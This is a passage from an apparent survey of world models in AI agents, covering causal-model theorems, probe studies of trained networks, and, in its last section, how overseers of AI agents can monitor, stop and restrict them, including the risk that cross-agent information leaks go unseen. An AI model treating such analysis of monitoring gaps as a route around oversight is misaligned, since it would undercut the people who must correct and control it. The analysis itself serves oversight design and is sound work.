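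The changes, or shifts, are local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. A mixture picks one of several interventions at random, with known probabilities. The theorem requires the agent's regret, here its shortfall in expected utility, to be at most δ under every local intervention and every mixture.

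It also requires that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. This excludes the cooling agent, whose fans change the temperature, but it covers an alarm in the same hall that decides whether to report a failed pump. Suppose an alert scores 4 points if the pump has failed and −1 if it has not, and silence scores 0. The pump's filter is clogged a quarter of the time. The pump fails 10% of the time when the filter is clogged and 2% when it is clean. An observer knows the scores but none of these percentages, and can work them out as follows:

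1. The observer asks what the alarm would do if someone clogged the filter. An alert would then score 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5 on average, so the alarm stays silent.
2. The observer asks what it would do if someone broke the pump. An alert would score 4, so the alarm sends one.
3. The observer mixes the two shifts, so that someone clogs the filter with probability q and otherwise breaks the pump. An alert now scores −0.5q + 4(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is below 0.889. By asking about many values of q, the observer finds that the alarm switches at 0.889.
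4. Working backwards, the observer concludes that an alert must score −0.5 with a clogged filter, so the chance of failure must be 10%.

If the observer repeats this with a clean filter, the switch comes at 0.816, which gives a 2% chance of failure. The two results differ, so the filter must affect the pump. If failing pumps clogged filters instead, forcing the filter into either state would leave the pump's overall failure rate at 4%, and both switches would come at 0.833. The observer can also recover the 4% by leaving the filter alone. Since 4% is a quarter of the way from 2% to 10%, the filter must be clogged a quarter of the time. The observer can work this out from the alarm's choices even though no score depends directly on the filter.

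The general proof applies the same step to one variable after another, starting with those that directly affect the utility. If the agent is optimal, this procedure recovers the exact causal model of everything that influences the utility, in almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as when one variable changes only the spread of another and the utility depends only on the average.

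If the agent has some regret, the recovered model is approximate, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ. An alarm with a regret of up to 0.1 points might switch slightly too early or too late, so the observer could only narrow the failure rate to between about 8 and 12% with a clogged filter and below 4.4% with a clean one. With a regret of up to 0.3 points, the ranges would be 3 to 16% and 0 to 9%. These overlap, so the observer could miss the filter's effect. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that weak causal links can be missing from the recovered model for this reason.

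They also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under such shifts. They present the two results as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem.

The integrator from the section on the internal model principle copes with a wide range of plants without modelling them. This does not contradict the theorem, because the integrator can measure the error after the plant changes and correct it over many steps, whereas the theorem's agents must make a good decision before they see any result. Feedback can therefore replace a causal model when a regulator has time to make mistakes and recover from them, but not when the first error is fatal, a case in which Ashby's homeostat also failed.

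### Goals made of many steps

In 2025, Richens and colleagues studied new goals instead of new environments, and let the agent's actions affect what happens next. Their environment has a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes.

A sub-goal specifies a set of acceptable states and actions, and whether the agent must reach that set now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare the chance that the repair will work with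 the chance of finding an engineer.

The agent has a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

Either-or goals reveal what the agent knows. Suppose that running the fans fast at 26 °C brings the inlet air to 25 °C at the next step with probability P, which the observer wants to find. The observer sets a goal with two alternatives:

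- Run the fans fast now, then try fast fans at 26 °C ten times and reach 25 °C at most k times.
- Run the fans slow now, then try fast fans at 26 °C ten times and reach 25 °C more than k times.

The agent's first action commits it to one alternative and so shows which one it is betting on. If P is 0.3, the chances are as follows.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% |
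| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |

A perfect agent bets on "more than k" until k reaches 3, then switches, so the observer estimates P as 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point. An agent with δ = 0.4 could switch at k = 2, because its 38% chance of winning the other bet is just over 0.6 times the 62% chance of winning "more than 2". The observer would then estimate P as 0.2.

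### How accurate the recovered model is

Richens and colleagues proved that the error of this estimate, written P̂, is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof goes as follows, with N tries and X successes:

1. Let k* be the value of k at which the agent switches. At k*, it bet on "at most k*". One step earlier, it bet on "more than k* − 1", which is the same as "at least k*". Each bet had at least 1 − δ times the chance of the alternative, so each had a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).
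2. X has a mean of NP and a variance of NP(1 − P). By Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, the chance that X lies t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below it. Combined with step 1, this puts k* within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean.
3. Dividing by N shows that k*/N is within √[P(1 − P)/(N(1 − δ))] of P.
4. Each try uses two sub-goals, one for running the fast fans at 26 °C and one for the result. With the opening action, the depth is n = 2N + 1, so N = (n − 1)/2, which gives the bound.

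For n = 51, or 25 tries, and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when P = 0.5. When P = 0.01, the error is at most about 0.021, which is about twice the probability, so the estimate could be zero. An event with a 1% chance per try has a 78% chance of never happening in 25 tries. Even a perfect agent would answer all these questions the same way for any probability below 2.7%. To guarantee an error of at most 0.001 for a 1% event, the agent would have to handle goals with about 22,000 sub-goals.

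Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited depth or some failures need not learn every rare transition. It cannot ignore all of them, though, because it has to handle every goal up to its maximum depth. Suppose fast fans have a 1% chance of tripping a circuit breaker at each step and slow fans have none. An agent with δ = 0.1 can ignore the difference for a goal that lasts one step. But if the goal is to keep the breaker from tripping for 50 steps, always using fast fans would succeed only 61% of the time, while always using slow fans would succeed every time. The agent must therefore take into account that slow fans are safer, even if nobody could infer the 1% risk from its choices.

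Even an agent with a high failure rate needs a model if its goals are deep enough. An agent with δ = 0.9 and a depth of 451 meets the same error limits as the agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 51.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound gives no information at n = 1, and a second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that no better proof could change this. The theorem covers agents that are optimal for every goal about the next state but may fail at longer goals. Nobody can deduce any limit on any transition probability from such an agent's choices.

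The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to reach each set of target states. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so any pattern of choices fits an environment where P is 0.01 as well as one where it is 0.99. A cooling agent that always picks the best fan speed for the next five minutes might contain only a list of the best speeds. Nobody could predict a temperature from that list, or from the eight-row table in the first section.

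### Testing the recovery method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action in each state could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

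After 500 steps of training, the mean error was 0.171 for questions of depth 10 and 0.155 for depth 600. After 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600, with almost all of the improvement coming by depth 100. The remaining error was probably in what the agents had learned. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

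The researchers measured an agent's ability as the greatest depth n at which its average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04. The error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. Good average performance was enough for the method to work in this environment.

However, each agent chose by planning with an explicit model that it had learned from its exploration. The recovery method had no access to that model, so the experiment is a fair test of whether a model can be recovered from an agent's choices. The theorem implies that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one if it became competent enough, but the experiment did not test this.

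### Why new environments demand more than new goals

According to Richens and colleagues, an agent that can adapt to changes in its environment needs strictly more knowledge than one that can serve new goals. The alarm example shows why. Suppose an agent's environment includes the filter and the pump, and both can change within the same time step. To plan for any goal, the agent needs only the chance of each combination:

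| | Pump fails | Pump works |
|---|---|---|
| Filter clogged | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Filter clean | 1.5% | 73.5% |

These figures fit equally well whether clogged filters damage pumps or failing pumps let dirt collect in filters. Under the second explanation, the filter is clogged in 62.5% of failures and 23.4% of the rest of the time. An agent could serve every goal perfectly without knowing which explanation is true. But if a maintenance crew fits clean filters everywhere, the failure rate falls to 2% under the first explanation and stays at 4% under the second, so an agent that has to adapt at once must know which is true.

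If fitting a clean filter were one of the agent's own actions, its world model would already include the effect. The agent needs the extra knowledge for disturbances that come from outside.

If logs record only how often clogged filters and failed pumps occur together, a designer cannot tell from them which causes which without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt conclude that no training method can turn such logs alone into an agent that is guaranteed to adapt. More data of the same type would not help, but records from halls where crews had replaced the filters would.

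The comparison between goals and shifts relies on two theorems with different settings, because the 2024 theorem excludes agents whose actions affect their environment. Richens and Everitt expect that theorem to extend to such agents, since they used the restriction mainly to simplify the proofs.

### Agents that randomize or cannot see the state

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never randomizes and always sees the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

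If an agent can randomize, the observer looks at which opening action it takes more often. The failure rate must be below ½, because an agent that tossed a fair coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker, with the error limit for n = 51 and δ = 0.1 rising from 0.105 to 0.19 when P = 0.5, and from 0.021 to 0.087 when P = 0.01. Cifuentes considers this natural because randomizing often lets an algorithm solve a problem with less understanding of it.

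The same guarantee holds when the agent cannot fully see the state and, surprisingly, even when all states look identical to it. The goals used to question the agent have no deadline, so after its first action it can move at random and will eventually run the fast fans at 26 °C as many times as the goal requires. It succeeds as often this way as it would by navigating. The agent only has to choose the right first action, which requires knowing whether P is high or low.

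The extension proves less than its title may suggest. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent for which all states looked the same could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal. Goals based on observations and penalties for delay are both common in practice. For example, an operator judges a cooling agent by thermometer readings and has no use for a correction that arrives a week late.

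Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for an agent that does not randomize. A goal such as "at most 12 successes in 25 tries" combines about 16.8 million sequences, one for each acceptable order of successes and failures. He replaced such goals with choices between two sequences, such as one success or a run of failures. If P = 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one success (30%), but prefers one success to four failures in a row (24%). The first preference implies that P is below 0.318, and the second that it is above 0.276. With these simpler goals, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

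### Agents that are good at only some things

All these guarantees depend on the agent's competence, and Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that real agents are competent only in some situations. They proved that if an agent has no memory, does not randomize and is less than optimal, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. Repetition can cause this. If an agent handles some situation only 90% as well as possible, it will achieve a goal that requires handling that situation ten times only about 35% as often as a perfect agent would.

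This weakens the argument that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if n is large enough, because few imperfect agents will stay within any failure rate when n is very large. It does not contradict the 2025 theorem itself, which fixes a maximum depth and uses only a small set of goals for each transition in its proof.

Lu and colleagues propose to test one transition at a time, so that failures elsewhere do not matter. If the agent has a failure rate of at most δ < ½ on questions about that transition, with n tries in each question, the error is at most

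1/[2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For 25 tries and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.055 when P = 0.5, about half the 2025 bound. When P = 0.01, it gives 0.025, slightly more than the 2025 bound. The second term does not shrink as the number of tries grows, so the 2025 bound is tighter for very deep goals.

Their procedure also takes the transition probability as an input and issues a certificate only if that probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. An auditor could use it to check whether an agent has learned the failure rate of a familiar pump, but would first have to know that rate.

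### Information that the agent may not use

The world model in these theorems is information in the agent's policy, which is its full set of responses to every goal and every history. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, and that the agent need not use it to plan. An agent could in principle be an enormous table of goals and actions. For the goals about fast fans, the table would contain "more than k" for low values of k and "at most k" for high ones. An observer could read P from the value of k where the entries change, even though nothing in the table would calculate a temperature.

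The result is still much stronger than the attributed models of Virgo and colleagues, which can be trivial, such as a doorstop's belief about its door. The recovered probabilities must be close to the true ones, with a numerical limit on the error. The method can also miss knowledge, because the observer would recover a poor model from an agent that has an excellent one but plans badly with it.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. This is right if it means that a sufficiently general agent must have the information about its environment that a model would contain. It does not rule out model-free training, which might produce that information anyway. They also infer that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment, which could limit such agents in environments too complex or changeable to model.

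Real environments also break the theorem's assumptions. Temperature varies continuously, and the transition probabilities drift as pumps wear out. The agent would then have to keep its knowledge up to date, and the theorem does not cover how quickly it must do so.

### A regulator with one goal

Most regulators have a far narrower task than the theorem's agents. Keeping the inlet air between 18 and 27 °C for a thousand steps is a goal of depth 1,000, but it is only one goal. To recover one transition probability with 25 tries, the observer has to compare how the agent responds to as many as 25 different goals. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, so recovering them one by one could mean testing the agent on 50,000 goals, or about 10,000 if the observer halves the range of k each time.

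No one can get answers to these questions from a thermostat, because it cannot be given another goal. Its responses show only what it does at each temperature. The same is true of the proportional controller and the integrator, which can keep the air within limits for years. The 2025 theorem would apply to the cooling agent only if operators could give it thousands of different instructions about sequences of states and actions, and it carried out all of them nearly as well as possible.

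## From 2024: trained models tested under changed conditions

The theorems of Richens and colleagues apply to agents that succeed at nearly every goal, or under nearly every change in their environment. Most neural networks instead learn a single task from examples. Researchers have therefore tested whether a network that does its task well contains the model you would expect, and how well it performs when conditions change.

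The first tests used probes, which are small programs that learn to read some fact from a network's internal activity. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the board. Probes could then read the state of the board from the network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) concluded that seven language models trained on Othello had all learned the board's layout.

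A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. In Othello, the list of moves determines where every disc is, so a network given the moves might encode the disc positions without using them.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". The networks learned to predict the next turn and could give directions for a new trip by generating one turn after another. They never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

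One network learned from the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points, a second from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three gave valid directions for at least 96% of new trips, and nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal. A probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues proved that a network whose predictions were exactly right in every situation would have recovered the whole map, but nearly right predictions imply much less. In their example, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

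They therefore devised two stricter tests. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The distinction test takes two different situations and looks at the continuations that are legal in only one of them. It measures how many of these the network accepts in that one alone. The two tests correspond to the two steps of Wentworth's proof, in which the smallest memory merges observations that imply the same thing and keeps the others apart.

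The last four columns of the table show the share of valid rides when the researchers forced detours. At each turn, with the probability shown, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
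| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes seems to have failed almost as soon as a turn was replaced. Rides in its training data average about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of replacement at each turn affects about 32% of rides, and 31% failed. The training data contained no examples of a taxi finding its way after leaving the shortest route. Random walks contain many such situations.

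The third network was also 17 times as large as the first and had 39 times as much training data. Size and data probably don't explain the difference, because the second network was as large as the third and had 14 times as much data as the first, yet it handled detours no better than the first. Similarly, an Othello network trained on computer-generated games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

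Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. Their algorithm kept to the real streets until a ride made this impossible. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers added random errors to correct rides at the same rate as the network's. The map drawn from these rides was much closer to the real one.

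The distinction score is probably too harsh on the networks trained on shortest routes, because nothing in their training rewarded giving even 1% probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction. Results are also sensitive to the choice of threshold, so *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't use one.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

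In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet. If it already used forces to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

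In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

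This design tests what a network can easily learn next, which is closer to practical use than a probe. The result shows that the network did not apply Newton's law to a new task, but it does not rule out that some part of the network computes forces in a form that the extra training did not use.

In the same paper, a network given further training to output the whole Othello board often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The network seemed to have learned to group positions by their legal moves, which is all it needs to predict a legal next move. The cooling agent likewise groups the states of the hall by the fan speed they need.

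*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to how the original network received its data. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated codes, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Without a good measure of distance, it could hardly have learned a force that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training. When a network received the last 100 positions, probes found the dimensions of the planet's ellipse, with an R² of about 0.998, but still not Newton's law. It was as if the network fitted Kepler's curve and continued it. When the network received only the last two positions, probes could read the force with an R² of about 0.999.

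The networks with Kepler's model, which fitted ellipses to 100 positions, predicted undisturbed orbits more accurately than those that used only the last two, because more positions average out noise better. But if a collision suddenly changed the planet's velocity, most of the 100 positions would belong to the old orbit and mislead the network, while the last two would soon be enough to predict the new one. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks need Newton's kind of model, based on force, to handle cases far outside their training. Their evidence that a network has such a model comes from probes, so it does not show that the network would use the model in a new task.

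### Inside the taxi network

The main rebuttal to the taxi study is *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), which examined the network trained on random walks and concluded that it contains a highly accurate map but sometimes fails to track its position on that map.

The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the network for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, these patterns identified the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network uses these patterns, the researchers edited its activity during a ride, replacing the pattern for the taxi's actual intersection with the pattern for another one near the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network's next turn was the one that would reach the destination from the new position. The network never made that turn without the edit, and it did so in only 8% of cases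 when given the pattern for a random intersection. This experiment shows that the network acts on the information about position, which a probe alone cannot show.

The network also represents the streets. Given an intersection and a legal turn, a probe could identify the next intersection in 89% of cases. The network has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi's turns stayed legal, but it rarely reached distant destinations.

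The network makes illegal turns because its patterns for different intersections overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can determine the turn instead. This tends to happen on long rides that are still far from their destination, which almost never occur in the training data. Training rides start 9 moves from their destination, while the trips used to draw the map typically needed 32. A turn chosen for the wrong intersection is often still legal at the right one, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns.

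This also undermines the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network had the right position after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test, and made its errors later, during the continuations. When they moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the position at the end of both routes was still almost always correct. A low score can therefore mean that the rides are difficult, even if the network treats both routes as leading to the same place.

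In a final check, strengthening the signal for the true position after every move raised the share of rides without illegal turns from 91.5 to 97.3%, which removed about two thirds of the faulty rides. Success under forced detours rose only from 63 to 72%, about a quarter of the possible improvement. Losing track of its position therefore seems to explain most of the network's impossible streets but only part of its trouble with detours.

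Some of that trouble came from too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained networks on the random walks for six passes instead of one in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025). With random detours at 75% of turns, an ordinary transformer completed 85% of rides validly, compared with 74% in the original study. A transformer also trained to predict its own next internal state reached 95%.

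### Better maps and wider disturbances

Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that an agent that copes with a wide enough set of changes must have a good causal model. The taxi networks fit this pattern. The table uses measurements by Beckmann and colleagues, who forced detours by making the taxi take the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Each turn had a 75% chance of being a forced detour until the taxi had only just enough moves left to reach its destination.

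| Training routes | Intersections identified reliably | Rides completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller network | 99.7% | 77.5% |

The rebuttal therefore doesn't show that the networks trained on shortest routes have a good map. They track the direction of the goal but have only a poor map, which is enough for their usual task. In the original study, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which gives no guarantee for agents with only single-step goals such as "reach this corner".

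The last two rows show that robustness also requires more than a map. Both networks could identify almost every intersection, but the smaller one lost its place about a third as often as the larger one. Richens and Everitt proved that an approximate causal model is enough for good decisions, but a network may still fail to use that model properly.

A network that fails under changed conditions may therefore still have a model. Failure under detours shows that the whole system is inadequate for that disturbance, but we have to examine the network's internals to find out whether the fault is in the map or in how the network uses it.

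These comparisons are only loose tests of the theorem. No taxi network succeeds often enough under heavy detours to meet the theorem's conditions, and the detours move the taxi without changing the streets. A closer test would close some streets, give the network a list of the closures, and check whether it could immediately plan around them.

### Language models in changing worlds

The 2024 taxi study also tested eight large language models on puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was only 0.21. This means that when two different sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, GPT-4 usually judged further statements differently depending on which set it had been given. These models are now old, and Beckmann and colleagues' results suggest caution in interpreting a low compression score.

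Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested five frontier models and 517 people in 43 small grid worlds. Each participant first explored a world with no goal set, then had to fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when the world's rules had changed, or plan a route to a target. This setup resembles the setting of Wentworth's theorem. People did substantially better than the models. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how people and models explored and revised their beliefs. Models released since may do better.

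*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests how well language models can simulate an environment by predicting the results of actions. With reasoning switched on, seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly predicted the environment's configuration in 99 to 100% of cases where an action left it unchanged, but in only 19 to 25% of cases where the action changed it. The high scores on the unchanged cases are weak evidence of an internal model, because a program that always predicted no change would score 100% on them.

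*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, a 2026 benchmark, tested networks that simulate physics, using five architectures and 25 sets of conditions. Greater scale, prior training and more complex data improved some results but did not make the networks consistently robust to unfamiliar conditions.

In other tests, the world changes while the agent is working. In *LiveGeo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models tasks in simulated versions of six real cities. For example, while an agent was choosing a restaurant for a group dinner, one restaurant might become unavailable and another might extend its opening hours. Performance fell by 70% in one version of the changing world and 79% in another, compared with the same tasks in an unchanging world. Performance was low to begin with, and even on basic tasks such as finding a suitable place, the best agent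 succeeded 38% of the time.

The size of the fall partly reflects the design, because the researchers chose events that made the original answer wrong, so an agent that never checked again was bound to fail. Zhou and colleagues found that agents often did not look for new information after the world had changed, and they identify this as a major cause of the fall. This is mainly a failure of sensing. Even with a better map of London, an agent would need to make another query to learn that a restaurant had just closed.

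Some changes come without a signal, so an agent has to infer them from its own failures. In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent must open a locked door with one of three keys, and the key that works changes without notice after 20 of 40 episodes. An agent that kept testing and revising an explicit world model solved most episodes both before and after the switch. A version with a frozen model rarely solved the two harder types of task, partly because of the switch and partly because these tasks had hidden rules that the model lacked from the start. For example, the agent could lift a box only when the door was shut.

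## 2026: how much an overseer must model

When an AI agent fails to notice that its world has changed, an overseer has to catch the mistake. An overseer is a person or program that watches an AI system's behaviour and can approve, correct or stop it, so it is a regulator. In Ashby's game, the agent plays D and picks a behaviour, the overseer picks a response, and the two choices together determine the outcome. The goal set contains the outcomes that the people responsible for the agent will accept.

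Several papers from 2026 use this comparison to work out what an overseer needs. The boldest concludes from the law of requisite variety that people cannot properly oversee AI agents without the help of software.

### Oversight as an inequality

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose a way for companies to govern large numbers of AI agents in *The CASE Framework*. They argue that the variety of the agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy, while a human supervisor's variety stays fixed. They conclude that unaided human oversight fails for mathematical reasons rather than managerial ones.

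Their first inequality is

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O),

where A is the agents' behaviour and O is the state of the oversight system. The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which can never exceed H(O). The inequality is therefore true of every overseer, even one that approves everything without looking. In that case both sides are zero. A condition that nobody can fail cannot show that human oversight fails.

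Ashby's law gives a version that an overseer can fail. If no two behaviours lead to the same outcome under the same response, then

H(E) ≥ H(A) − I(A;O),

where O is now the overseer's response and E is the outcome. If only one outcome is acceptable, H(E) has to be zero, so the responses must carry as much information as the behaviour contains. This is probably what Telukunta and colleagues had in mind. But the condition about different outcomes rarely holds in oversight, because people are happy to accept many of an agent's behaviours as they are.

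Their second inequality is

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents),

where G is the gain from software that sorts cases, summarizes them and passes only the exceptions to a person. Telukunta and colleagues want this to hold at the busiest moment, not just on average, and would block deployment if it doesn't. They also propose it as a test of the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

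If we measure variety by counting states, a person with eight responses needs a gain of 128 to oversee an agent with 1,024 behaviours. Suppose software sorts the behaviours into eight groups of 128 and the person chooses a response to each group. If the behaviours within a group need different repairs, the software must also distinguish among those 128 to choose the right repair. Of the 10 bits of selection, the person supplies 3 and the software supplies 7. The software is therefore also an overseer, and it must distinguish behaviours that the person never sees.

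An auditor would also struggle to apply the test, because Telukunta and colleagues concede that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate in practice. Their own evidence includes no such estimate. They used language models to classify 62 publicly reported failures of AI agents, and weaknesses in human supervision played some part in 69%. They also expected supervision to be the most common weak point in 35 public deployments, but controls on interactions between agents were weakest, or tied for weakest, in all 35. These figures suggest that supervision often fails, but they are not evidence that a lack of variety is the cause.

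The claim about combinatorial growth depends on whether the agents interact. Two hundred independent agents with 10 bits of behaviour each have 1,024²⁰⁰ joint behaviours, but specifying one takes only 2,000 bits. If each agent's mistakes can be handled separately, twice as many agents need twice as much oversight. The work grows faster when a violation involves more than one agent. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives the example of one agent that may read confidential documents about a deal and another that may send messages to a trading desk. Both actions are allowed, but information from the documents must not reach the messages. An overseer that checks each agent separately cannot detect such a leak. Two hundred agents form 19,900 pairs, and an overseer might have to watch each one for forbidden flows of information.

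### An agent with 1,024 behaviours

If a single agent has 1,024 equally likely behaviours (10 bits) and each needs its own repair, the overseer needs 1,024 responses, also 10 bits. An overseer with eight responses would leave at least 128 different outcomes. In this case, the argument from requisite variety works as Telukunta and colleagues intend.

Now suppose that 960 of the behaviours are harmless and the other 64 fall into four groups of 16, each with one repair. The overseer needs only five responses, the four repairs and doing nothing. Since it does nothing 94% of the time, its responses carry only 0.46 bits per behaviour. If the agent learned another thousand harmless behaviours, its variety would rise but the overseer would need no new responses.

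*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to AI agents. It requires both the number of responses and the number of distinguishable internal states to match the variety of the environment. The paper is right to separate responses from internal states, but its condition is too strict, because many states of the environment can share a response.

If stopping the agent is always safe, the overseer needs only one response to prevent harm. It can stop the agent every time without looking at what it does, but the agent then does no useful work. The overseer needs to tell harmful behaviours from harmless ones only to avoid needless stops. If 16 of the 1,024 behaviours are harmful, a perfect overseer needs two responses, "continue" and "stop", and 0.12 bits of information per behaviour.

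Real overseers make mistakes, and harmful behaviours are often rare, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose an overseer stops all 16 harmful behaviours but also 5% of the harmless ones. It would then make about 50 needless stops. A manager who finds that three quarters of the stops were mistakes may start overriding the overseer.

Stopping is not always safe, either. If someone stops the cooling agent during a heavy load, the servers keep heating the hall, and the air may pass 27 °C unless the fans switch to full speed by default. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database might leave both copies unusable. The overseer also has to stop the agent in time, because if it reads the log an hour later, it cannot recall a confidential file the agent has already sent. Building a safe state for the agent to stop in may therefore help the overseer more than adding another hundred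 possible repairs.

Limiting the agent also makes oversight easier. If the designer removes tools until only 32 behaviours remain, even an overseer that needs a separate repair for each behaviour needs only 5 bits. But the agent is often a regulator too, and it now has only 32 responses to its own disturbances. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes this as a trade-off between variety and alignment, because rules that keep a subsystem aligned usually reduce what it can do.

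The same paper distinguishes intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do. A supervisor whose screen offers 1,024 repairs, but who approves everything, has 10 bits of intrinsic variety and no effective variety. The paper's example is a person who oversees an assembly process too complex to follow, cannot decide what to do, and so does nothing; more options would not help them.

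The paper also makes clear that an overseer does not have to control every detail. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep, because the shepherd only cares where the flock goes. Similarly, someone responsible for 200 purchasing agents might only need to keep their total spending under a limit. Cutting off the shared bank account would do that, whatever purchases the agents were about to make. So the claim that unaided human oversight fails mathematically is false in general, although it may be true of particular agents and goals.

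### One-bit verdicts that are hard to compute

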